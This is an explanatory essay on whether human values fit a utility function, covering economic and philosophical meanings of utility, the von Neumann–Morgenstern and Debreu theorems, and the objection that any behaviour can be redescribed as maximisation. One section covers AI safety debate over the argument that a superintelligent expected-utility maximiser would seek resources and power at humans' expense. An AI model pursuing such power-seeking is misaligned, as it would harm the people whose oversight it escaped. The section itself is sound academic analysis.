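# Does human value fit a utility function? What the claim means and how to test it

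## What do people mean by a "utility function"?

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each option or outcome, with higher numbers for those that rank higher. An economist and a moral philosopher can both say "Anna has a utility function" and mean different things. The economist usually means that Anna's preferences are consistent enough to represent with numbers. The philosopher may mean that each way her life could go would be good for her to some degree, regardless of what she would choose. Psychologists and AI researchers use the term in other ways. So there are several disputes over whether human values fit a utility function, and an argument that works in one may not apply to another.

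### Preferences, lotteries and averages

The simplest utility functions start from a preference relation, which records, for any two options, whether a person ranks one at least as high as the other. If Anna ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −50. Economists call either assignment an ordinal utility function because only the order of the numbers has meaning.

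Decision theorists describe an option with an uncertain result as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The oldest way to price a money lottery is by its expected value, which is the sum of the prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Moscati gives an early example in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens imagined a game in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand and keeps what is in it. He priced the game at five shillings, half of three plus half of seven. Someone who ranks money lotteries only by their expected value is risk-neutral about money.

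Given a choice between $100 for certain and a coin toss for $200 or nothing, Anna takes the $100, although the two have the same expected value. The philosopher John Broome uses this pair of options in *Lessons from economics* to explain Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 theory, in which people average something other than money. Suppose Anna assigns each sum of money a number equal to its square root, a rule that another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had suggested ten years earlier. The certain $100 then gets 10, while the toss gets the average of 0 and 14.1, or about 7.1, which is called its expected utility. Since 7.1 is roughly the square root of 50, Anna would give up the toss for any certain sum above $50.

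Cramer used square roots to address a harder case, which Moscati also recounts. A coin game pays one écu (an old French coin) if tails first comes up on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds half an écu to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet Cramer thought that no sensible person would pay an unlimited price to play. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the game's expected utility is about 1.7, the same as the utility of receiving just under three écus for certain.

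The outcomes need not be sums of money. In one of Moscati's examples, a man's utility function assigns 60,000 to a holiday in Greece and −7 to losing the five euros he paid for a lottery ticket. The ticket has one chance in 10,000 of winning the holiday, so buying it has an expected utility of about −1. Moscati notes that the meaning of the 60,000 is controversial. People who use the term "utility function" interpret such numbers in at least five ways.

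### Five things the numbers can measure

Modern economists use "utility" in its weakest sense. Broome explains that in their textbooks, one thing has more utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. The economist David Friedman writes in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"* that saying an apple has more utility for him than an orange means predicting that he would take the apple. A person's preferences maximise her utility by definition, so saying that they do tells us nothing about her. The function is only an index of choices, so differences between the numbers mean nothing, and neither do comparisons between people. Anna's tea could just as well have been given a 3 as a 100, so it makes no sense to ask whether she gets more utility from it than Ben does.

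Decision theorists mean something stricter by an expected-utility function. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers whichever lottery has the higher probability-weighted average, which gives meaning to the differences between the numbers. For example, Anna's square roots assign 0, 10 and 20 to $0, $100 and $400. The average of 0 and 20 is 10, so she is indifferent between $100 for certain and a coin toss for $400 or nothing. Saying that the step from $0 to $100 equals the step from $100 to $400 means only that she is indifferent between these two options. Squaring her numbers gives 0, 100 and 400, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. But the toss now averages 200 and the certain $100 gets only 100, which wrongly implies that Anna prefers the toss.

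The harmless changes have the form v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is positive. They move the zero and resize the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but keep the ratios between differences the same. Economists call this kind of scale cardinal. Each person's zero and unit remain arbitrary, so a step of 10 for Anna still can't be compared with a step of 10 for Ben.

The differences show how Anna gambles, and anyone who wants to read them as amounts of desire or benefit has to supply a further argument. Broome quotes a 1951 warning from the economist Kenneth Arrow that one could keep the squared scale and describe the same behaviour by saying that the person maximises the expected value of its square root. Taking the plain average is a convenient convention.

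The third use is much older. For the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, utility concerned pleasure and pain. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) revived this idea as "experienced utility" and contrasted it with "decision utility", the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, despite their very different experienced utilities.

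People with ordinary memories can show the same gap. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed, without their knowledge, to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus some milder pain. Asked which to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer trial, as did 65 percent of a second group of 37. Kahneman and colleagues favour the explanation that people remember an episode by averaging its worst moment with its end, and give almost no weight to how long it lasted. An index of those people's choices ranks the longer trial above the shorter one, even though it caused more pain in total. The samples were small, the episodes were brief, and Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative,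 but one clear case is enough to show that what people choose can differ from what hurts them least.

Pleasure also comes on a different scale. Kahneman and colleagues assume that people can say which of two moments is better and which moments are neutral, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They add three conditions:

- a neutral stretch of time changes nothing when added to an episode;
- raising the pleasure of a moment never makes the whole worse;
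- swapping one stretch for another with a higher total raises the whole.

These assumptions imply that an episode's total is the sum over time of the pleasure at each moment, suitably rescaled. The total has a true zero and only its unit is arbitrary, so it is meaningful to say that one operation was twice as bad as another.

They also defend comparisons between people, which most economists had given up. An observer in the room estimated the discomfort of each of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. This is decent evidence that people use a common scale for reporting pain, but weaker evidence about the pain itself, because a stoical patient might show and report less pain than she felt.

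Moral philosophers often use "utility" for goodness, meaning how good an outcome is for a person or overall, and economists do the same when they judge policies. Broome describes the usual formula, in which the value of a state of affairs depends on everyone's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ). If W is simply their sum, the view is utilitarian. Adding makes sense only if a unit for Anna is the same amount of good as a unit for Ben, so a utilitarian needs both meaningful differences and comparisons between people. Neither is needed just to rank outcomes. Goodness need not be pleasure or expected utility. Hedonists equate it with pleasure, but Kahneman and colleagues are careful not to, and they apply their measure only where a separate value judgement has made pleasure and pain the relevant standard. Some economists, including John Harsanyi, have equated goodness with expected utility. Broome thinks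 the double meaning of "utility" misled them, though he grants that Harsanyi had a better argument available.

Finally, in AI research, a utility function is often the objective that a machine pursues, whether a programmer wrote it down or training produced it. A reward function, the numerical signal that training pushes a system to increase, is related but not always the same thing. The standard example is a machine whose only objective is to produce paperclips. For that machine, one outcome has more utility than another exactly when it contains more paperclips. Utility here measures only how well an outcome meets the objective, so the term doesn't imply that paperclips are good. The size of the differences in utility matters if the machine has to choose between a small chance of a million paperclips and the certainty of ten, but a program that picks the best of several known results uses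 only their order. There is no common scale for comparing the machine's utilities with a person's.

People mix these meanings within a single conversation. In *Against utility functions*, a discussion thread from the forum LessWrong, one participant suspects that others say "utility function" when they mean "good" or "our values", and would reserve the term for computer programs. Another replies that a utility function is the structure any consistent preference ordering must have once probabilities are involved.

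### How economists changed the meaning

In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1999) recounts in *'Utility'* that Bentham narrowed the word to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure, good or happiness, which he treated as the same thing. William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. Later economists applied the word to the object's effect instead of the object itself, so a person's utility came to mean the good she receives.

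Jevons and his contemporaries hoped to measure utility as one measures length, by finding a unit and counting how many units a thing contains. They never found one, according to Beck and Alexandrova's review of Moscati's *Measuring Utility*. Early in the twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of demand and market equilibrium needed only an ordering of preferences. By the 1940s, according to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), economists had rewritten their subject in terms of preferences and had apparently got rid of utility for good, along with its tie to utilitarianism.

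In *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati argues that the idea of a utility scale with meaningful differences and an arbitrary zero emerged from a debate that Pareto began. The debate was about whether people can rank changes, for instance by judging that going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from C to D. Paul Samuelson called such a scale "cardinal" in 1938, though most participants, including Samuelson, concluded that nobody could obtain one. Moscati's account differs from popular histories, which say that economists started with cardinal utility and gave it up for ordinal utility.

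In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined differences in utility by how a person ranks lotteries, rather than by how large an improvement feels. People make this kind of ranking whenever they buy insurance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's ranking of lotteries meets certain conditions, an expected-utility function exists that reproduces it. The differences in utility then describe how that person chooses under risk.

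Economists then argued over whether the old utility had come back. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage at first treated the old and new utility as one function. William Baumol objected that if utility is only ordinal, one can redraw its curve at will, so the curve cannot also describe a person's attitude to risk. According to Beck and Alexandrova, Friedman answered by separating an ordinal function, which ranks outcomes that are certain, from a cardinal one, which predicts choices among lotteries. Samuelson was also a severe critic at first, according to Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, but from the early 1950s expected utility theory dominated the economics of risk for some four decades. The word "utility" kept both senses. Bernoulli himself wrote in Latin of *emolumentum*, which Broome would translate as "benefit" or "good", but the English version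 of 1954 has "utility".

### What "human value" refers to

"Human value" is just as ambiguous. It may refer to what people choose, what they would prefer after considering the facts, or what is in fact good. In the cold-water trials, most participants chose the longer trial. Yet Kahneman and colleagues report that when they described a long and a short episode of this kind and asked people to choose between them, almost everyone took the short one. If less pain is better, other things being equal, then considered preference and goodness both favor the short trial, while most participants' actual choices favored the long one.

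A person's considered preferences can also differ from what is good for her. Economists tend to assume that a thing is better for a person exactly when she prefers it. Some think her good is getting what she prefers, and others suppose that she prefers what is good for her. Broome points out that either assumption could be wrong. For example, a parent may prefer, after full reflection, to give up her own comfort for her child's.

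Putting the two halves together gives at least the following claims, each with its own kind of counterevidence.

| Meaning of "utility function" | "Human value fits a utility function" then means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Index of choices | Some set of numbers puts a person's options in the order in which she ranks them | She ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A |
| Expected-utility function | Some set of numbers on outcomes, averaged by probability, reproduces her ranking of lotteries | A pattern of choices among lotteries that no such numbers can reproduce |
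| Pleasure or satisfaction | What people value is pleasure, and it comes in amounts | People who knowingly, and on reflection, rank a less pleasant life higher |
| Goodness | Outcomes stand in an order of better and worse, or have amounts of goodness, whatever anyone prefers | Two outcomes of which neither is better, and which are not equally good either |
| A machine's objective | Someone could specify an objective whose pursuit would give people what they value | Repeated failures, in which a machine does well by its objective and people reject the result |

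Experimenters can look directly for the first two kinds of counterevidence. Records of choices can't settle whether one outcome can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, which is a question for philosophical argument. Failures of a machine's objective are easy to observe but hard to interpret, because each one shows only that the objective somebody wrote down was wrong, and a better one might still exist.

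## What must preferences be like for a utility function to exist?

Two of the meanings in the table, the index of choices and the expected-utility function, are precise enough that mathematicians have proved which conditions a person's preferences must meet for each to exist. The conditions for an index of choices are fairly weak. Those for an expected-utility function are much stronger, because a few numbers assigned to outcomes must reproduce the person's ranking of every lottery over those outcomes.

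### A finite list of options

For a finite menu, a utility function exists if Anna's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

Each option's utility can be the number of options on the menu that it beats or ties with, including itself. If Anna ranks tea first, coffee and juice joint second, and water last, then tea gets 4, coffee and juice get 3 each, and water gets 1.

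The same method works for any finite menu. If A ranks at least as high as B, then by transitivity A beats or ties with everything that B beats or ties with, so A's count can't be lower. If Anna strictly prefers A to B, A's count is higher because it includes A itself, which B's count doesn't. These cases cover every pair because completeness means that Anna can rank any two options.

Both conditions are also necessary. If Anna preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, tea's number would have to be higher than itself. If she couldn't compare two jobs, any numbers we gave them would wrongly imply that she prefers one or values them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness is guaranteed if "preference" just means what a person picks, since she has to pick something. Completeness is open to doubt if "preference"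 means a judgement about which option is better.

### Infinite sets of options

Counting fails when there are infinitely many options, because two options can both beat infinitely many others, even if one is better than the other. If the options can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one, we can use weights instead. The first option gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and each option's utility is the total weight of everything it beats or ties with. The weights add up to 1, so every total is finite, and the earlier proof still works.

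Quantities that vary smoothly, such as lengths of time, can't form such a list, and completeness and transitivity are then not enough to guarantee a utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that a finance textbook by Fama and Miller treats the two conditions as sufficient even for such quantities, and he calls that claim "totally false".

The standard counterexample is a person with lexicographic preferences, which work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose Ben ranks possible lives by their length and looks at money only to break exact ties, so one more second of life outweighs any amount of money. His preferences are complete and transitive, but we can't represent them by giving a fixed number of points per year of life and per dollar. If a year is worth a million points and a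 dollar is worth one, two million dollars would outweigh a year. Giving more points per year would only increase the amount of money needed to outweigh it.

No scoring rule can represent Ben's preferences. Suppose he did have a utility function. He prefers 80 years of life with $1 to 80 years with nothing, so there is a gap between the numbers for those two lives. The same is true for every other length of life. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so we can pick one fraction for each length. Ben also prefers a longer life with nothing to a shorter life with $1, so the gap for the longer life lies wholly above the gap for the shorter one, and no two lengths share a fraction. But the fractions can be put in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a continuous line can't. There are therefore more possible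 lengths of life than fractions, so the utility function can't exist.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu published a condition that rules out cases like Ben's. (He later corrected a gap in his proof.) The condition is that preferences are continuous, meaning they don't jump when quantities change by tiny amounts. More exactly, if every option in a series is at least as good as B, and the series closes in on an option A, then A is also at least as good as B. The same must hold for "at most as good". Ben's preferences fail this condition. He prefers 80 years and a day with no money to 80 years with $1, and he still would if the extra day were an hour or a second. As the extra time shrinks, these lives close in on exactly 80 years with no money, which he ranks *below* 80 years with $1.

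Debreu's theorem, applied to bundles of finitely many goods, is that complete, transitive and continuous preferences always have a utility function, which can itself be continuous. The weights from the numbered list help to explain why. Bundles whose quantities are all fractions can form a numbered list, and continuity guarantees that whenever Anna prefers one bundle to another, some bundle on the list ranks between them. So we can score every bundle by the total weight of the listed bundles that it beats or ties with. If she prefers A to B, A's total includes the bundle that ranks between them, and B's doesn't. (Making the function continuous takes more work.)

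Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. For example, someone might place extra value on reaching her eightieth birthday, so her preferences jump at that age. We can still represent them by adding a bonus to her utility at 80.

Whether Ben has a utility function also depends on what we count as a number. Rizza shows that lexicographic orderings do have utility functions if the values needn't be real numbers. For example, we could allow an infinitely small quantity ε, where even a trillion times ε is less than any positive real number, and give a life of x years and y dollars the value x + εy. Ben's preferences are orderly, but they have too many levels to fit on the real number line. If an observer recorded his life to the nearest second and his money to the nearest cent, each up to some limit, the list of options would be finite again, and numbering them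 from worst to best would give Ben an ordinary utility function.

### Four conditions on lotteries

Numbers that represent a ranking of certain outcomes don't yet tell us how a person ranks lotteries over them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the extra conditions. In its modern form, it covers lotteries over a finite set of outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions, usually called the VNM axioms:

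- **Completeness:** as above, the person can rank any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** as above, but for any three lotteries.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two lotteries doesn't change which she prefers.

The theorem is that an expected-utility function exists for a person if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. It also relies on a technical assumption that she doesn't care how many stages a lottery has. For example, she treats a 50 percent chance of winning a ticket that itself has a 50 percent chance of a prize as a 25 percent chance of the prize.

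Continuity here concerns small changes in probability, whereas Debreu's condition concerned small changes in quantity. It rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of risking death for $10. Many people think they would refuse any such risk, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being hit by a car. Continuity is also hard to refute by experiment, because someone who refuses a one-in-a-million risk might accept a one-in-a-trillion risk, and no finite series of refusals can show that she would refuse every risk.

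Ben fails this condition even with three outcomes. Let A be 80 years with $1, B be 80 years with nothing, and C be 79 years with nothing. If he compares lotteries first by average length of life, a lottery between A and C is worse than B if it has any chance of C, while A for certain is better. No lottery between A and C is therefore as good as B, so he has no expected-utility function over the three outcomes, although an ordinal one is easy to find.

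### Building the function from a person's answers

The proof of the theorem gives a method for finding the utilities. For a third person, Clara, and the four outcomes $0, $40, $60 and $100, the method starts by setting the utility of the best outcome, $100, to 1 and the utility of the worst, $0, to 0.

Next, Clara chooses between $40 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. She takes the $40 if the ticket has no chance of winning, and the ticket if it is sure to win. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 50 percent, $40 gets a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between $60 for certain and a ticket with a 70 percent chance of winning, $60 gets a utility of 0.7.

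| Outcome for certain | Equally good ticket for $100 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0 |
| $40 | 50% | 0.5 |
| $60 | 70% | 0.7 |
| $100 | 100% | 1 |

We can use the numbers from Clara's answers to predict her preferences between lotteries that nobody has asked her about. For example, a coin flip that pays $40 on heads and $60 on tails has an expected utility of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6. A ticket with a 60 percent chance of paying $100 also has an expected utility of 0.6, so Clara should find the two equally good.

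To see why, we can replace the coin flip's prizes one at a time. Clara is indifferent between $40 and a 50 percent ticket, so we replace the $40 with that ticket. She is also indifferent between $60 and a 70 percent ticket, so we replace the $60 with that one. The coin now decides which ticket she gets. Half the time she gets the 50 percent ticket, which adds 25 percentage points to her overall chance of winning $100, and otherwise she gets the 70 percent ticket, which adds 35. Altogether she has a 60 percent chance of $100 and otherwise gets nothing.

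We can do the same with any lottery over the four outcomes. If it gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, replacing each outcome with its equally good ticket leaves Clara with a single chance of $100, equal to

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the lottery's expected utility. On this scale, an expected utility is a probability of getting the best outcome, and Clara ranks lotteries by that probability. The theory averages utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, because of the ordinary rule for combining probabilities in stages.

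Clara isn't risk-neutral about money, since she is indifferent between the coin flip, which pays $50 on average, and the 60 percent ticket, which pays $60.

### Where independence comes in

The coin-flip argument uses independence each time it swaps a prize. Clara has told us only that she is indifferent between $40 and a 50 percent ticket when each is offered alone. Independence implies that she is also indifferent between a coin flip that pays $40 on heads and one that pays the ticket on heads, if both pay $60 on tails. Independence applies here because both flips mix in the same third lottery, $60, in the same proportion.

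The proof also requires that Clara prefer a higher chance of the best outcome, which follows from independence. We can arrange a 70 percent ticket and a 50 percent ticket so that both pay $100 on the same 50 chances in a hundred and nothing on another 30. On the remaining 20, the first ticket pays $100 and the second pays nothing. By independence, the 80 shared chances don't affect which ticket Clara prefers. She prefers $100 to nothing, so she prefers the first ticket.

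But she might resist the swaps because she values a guarantee. The coin flip guarantees her at least $40, while a 60 percent ticket leaves her with nothing four times in ten. She could therefore prefer the flip to the ticket and still mean what she said about $40 and $60. Independence rules this out, because it requires her to value the prize for heads the same way whatever the prize for tails is.

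The usual reason given for accepting independence is that a lottery's prizes exclude each other. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but nobody who plays Clara's lottery ends up with both the $40 and the $60. People disagree about whether this reason is good enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't list independence among their axioms, and its absence caused years of confusion. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, by Fishburn and Wakker, explains how they had assumed it implicitly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility" to mean, in effect, a whole class of lotteries that a person finds equally good, and they took it for granted that such classes can be mixed just as lotteries can. But mixing classes makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of the mixture, which is another way of stating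 independence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with physical quantities such as mass. If you join two objects and then replace one with another of the same mass, the total mass stays the same. Fishburn and Wakker note that experience has put this fact about mass beyond dispute, but not the corresponding claim about preferences.

Norman Dalkey saw the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed his paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each published the condition in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Friedman and Savage had claimed in 1948 that it was enough for the theorem if a mixture of two lotteries never ranked above the better one or below the worse one. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Samuelson convinced Savage by letter in 1950 that this was too weak and that expected utility required full independence.

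### Scale, zero and other people

We chose 0 and 1 for Clara's worst and best outcomes, but any other pair would have worked as long as the best outcome got the higher number. Suppose we had chosen 20 and 70. Clara is indifferent between $40 and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, so $40 must get 45, halfway between 20 and 70. She is also indifferent between $60 and a 70 percent chance of the best outcome with a 30 percent chance of the worst, so $60 must get 55, seven-tenths of the way from 20 to 70. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 50, plus 20.

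Once we fix two of the numbers, Clara's answers determine the rest, so any two expected-utility functions for her differ only in their zero point and unit.

Because of the same freedom, we can't use the numbers to compare people. Anna's square-root scale, rescaled to run from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100, gives $40 about 0.63, while Clara's gives it 0.5. This means that Anna wouldn't swap $40 for less than a 63 percent chance of $100, while Clara would accept a 50 percent chance. It doesn't show that $40 benefits Anna more than Clara.

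Suppose we have $100 for one of them and $40 for the other, and want the highest total utility. Giving Clara the $100 produces a total of about 1.63, and giving it to Anna produces 1.5, so Clara should get it. Doubling all of Anna's utilities doesn't change how she ranks lotteries, but now giving Clara the $100 produces about 2.26 and giving it to Anna produces 2.5, so Anna should get it.

Two people with the same preferences over every lottery could still differ in how much is at stake for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who agree about three holiday destinations. For one, the destinations range from living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range only from bad to quite bad. We could set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, but that would be a further decision about how to treat people, which the four conditions do not support.

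### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Clara knew the odds on her tickets, but people making decisions usually don't. In 1954 Savage showed how to derive probabilities and utilities together from preferences among acts, where an act determines an outcome for each way the world might turn out to be. He starts with bets that have the same prize. If Anna would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it snows, she presumably thinks rain more likely. This inference works only if her preference doesn't depend on the size of the prize and she wants the prize just as much whatever the weather, so Savage requires both. He also requires the "sure-thing principle", a relative of independence, which says that when two acts have the same outcome in some event, that outcome makes no difference to which she prefers. Comparisons with coin tosses then give exact probabilities. If Anna would rather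 bet on rain than on five of the eight equally likely results of three tosses, but would rather bet on six of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 5/8 and 6/8, and more tosses narrow the range. Once each event has a probability, her acts become lotteries, and the construction we used for Clara gives her utilities. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. However, Savage requires preferences over every possible pairing of events with outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some pairings are nonsense, such as an act whose outcome in cold weather is drinking lemonade in hot weather.

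### What the theorem leaves open

Clara doesn't have to calculate anything. She answered questions about tickets, and we built the function from her answers. Someone who had never heard of probability could meet the four conditions out of habit, and even someone who tries to calculate could break them by making an arithmetic mistake.

The numbers also don't measure satisfaction, just as Anna's square roots didn't. On Clara's scale, the first $40 adds 0.5 and the last $40 adds 0.3, but she may enjoy both equally and be cautious about gambling.

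The theorem is conditional. It doesn't establish whether anyone's preferences meet its conditions, or whether they should, but we can use it to find out that someone's preferences don't. If Clara prefers the coin flip to the 60 percent ticket, then no numbers assigned to $0, $40, $60 and $100, when averaged by probability, can reproduce both that preference and her two earlier answers.

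## Can any behaviour be described as maximising utility?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising utility if nothing limits what the utility function may depend on. Clara's preference for the coin flip counts against her having an expected-utility function only because we settled on the four outcomes before she answered. Someone determined to call her a maximiser can instead assign utilities to whatever she does, or to ever finer descriptions of what she gets, and either method works for anybody.

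### Scoring whatever a person does

Suppose Anna takes tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over water on Tuesday and water over tea on Wednesday. If she strictly prefers what she takes each time, no numbers for the three drinks fit her choices. But we can score her acts instead of the drinks. We give 1 each to taking tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and water on Wednesday, and 0 to anything else she might have done. Her choices score 3 and any others would have scored less, so she maximises this function.

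The general version replaces the day of the week with h, the whole history of the world up to the moment of choice:

U(h, a) = 1 if the person does a after history h, and 0 if not.

The 0-and-1 function also works for lotteries. If Clara takes the coin flip, the function gives 1 to taking it however the coin lands, so the flip has an expected utility of 1 and the ticket has 0. An even simpler function gives every outcome the same number, so whatever Anna does, nothing else would have scored higher. We can rule out this constant function by showing that she isn't indifferent, for example by getting her to pay a penny to swap one drink for another. But this doesn't rule out the 0-and-1 function, because we can assign 1 to paying the penny too.

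The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against an argument about advanced AI. In his summary of the argument, a superintelligent machine would follow the principles of rationality and therefore satisfy the VNM axioms, so we could model it as an expected-utility maximiser, which would seek resources and power at our expense. Shah answered that a robot that just twitches on the ground also maximises some utility function, so the axioms alone can't show that a machine will pursue goals. He accepts that the argument works for a machine that already cares about something fairly simple, but that is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the axioms.

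### Three replies to the construction

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses the point. He notes that every object, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximises some function of this kind. But such a function doesn't help anyone predict what the object will do next. In Anna's case, we can't fill in Thursday's entry until we have seen what she drinks that day.

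Fernandez would ask whether we predict something better, or with less effort, by treating it as a maximiser than by describing its mechanism. For a chess program we usually do, because asking what we would do to win is much quicker than working through the code by hand. For the twitching robot, he compares two programs that predict its behaviour. One prints "twitch" over and over, while the other models the whole world and picks the act that maximises a function favouring the robot's actual twitches. The second program is longer, but its predictions are no better.

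Shah replied that the answer then depends on who is predicting. Some of his relatives can predict a laptop best by imagining that it has goals, but that gives them no reason to fear it. This objection matters little for our question about Anna, because we can keep the same observer and ask which of two models predicts more of her choices.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two other points against Shah. First, an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Second, an observer may be able to rationalise behaviour that is inconsistent given the system's internal workings. She imagines a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week, a dollar more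 than for the basic membership, and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant's goal was exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its program gives weight to both better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently at each step, then it is wasting money by its own measures, and its designers have a reason to fix it.

Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict. Grace thinks inconsistent preferences create a similar pressure to change. She doesn't claim to know how strong it is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

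Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on Grace's essay that nobody has explained what these inner preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that a preference tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but Ngo pointed out that this again describes behaviour. He compared expected utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and they resemble something real, but it doesn't follow that people have them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system that told doctors whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agreed that it would help doctors choose patients, but he wouldn't want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver.

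Besides observing Anna's choices, we can ask her whether she had noticed the cycle and whether it bothers her, although people sometimes misreport their reasons. Even Grace's footnote requires more than the 0-and-1 function does, since the same outcomes must be chosen in different circumstances. That requirement rules out behaviour only if we can say when two outcomes are the same.

### Splitting outcomes

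Broome has an example about this, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. No three numbers fit. But Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, which isn't a worry when he turns down Rome. So we can count two ways of staying at home, and four numbers are enough:

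| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative was Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, when the alternative was mountaineering | 1 |

The same move breaks any cycle. If someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, we treat "A when B was available" as a different outcome from "A when C was available". If we label every option with its alternatives in this way, no outcome ever appears in two different choice situations, so no two of them can conflict. Transitivity still applies to Maurice's preference between the two ways of staying at home, but nobody can offer him that choice, because each way comes with a different alternative. Nothing he could ever do would break the condition. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that, without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms". (Some philosophers use a similar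 device to recast moral rules as things to maximise.)

We can also split the outcomes of lotteries. To explain why Clara prefers the coin flip, we could say that a losing ticket leaves her with "$0 and regret at having passed up a guaranteed gain", and give this outcome a utility of −0.2. The 60 percent ticket then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.52, which is less than the coin flip's 0.6.

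But Clara would also have passed up a guaranteed gain if she had taken one of the tickets in her earlier answers and lost. She was indifferent between $40 and a 50 percent ticket, so if losing brings the same regret, $40 has a utility of only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4. By the same reasoning, $60 has a utility of 0.64. The coin flip is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.52, the same as the ticket, so regret explains her preference only if we also assume that losing hurts more after passing up the flip than it does, on average, after passing up a certain $40 or $60.

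Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find a similar gap in a common defence of expected utility against the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between lotteries. The defence counts the regret of someone who gambles and gets nothing, but not that of someone who plays safe and then learns that the gamble would have paid more. They also object that the defence succeeds too easily, because it stops the choices from breaking the axiom without explaining why anyone would make them.

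Some philosophers don't share their doubts. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that Richard Bradley largely endorses redefining outcomes in such cases. Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the averaging rule and constrain the utility function, though he grants that for some purposes it may be more convenient to assign utilities only to material goods and change the rule.

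### The last apple

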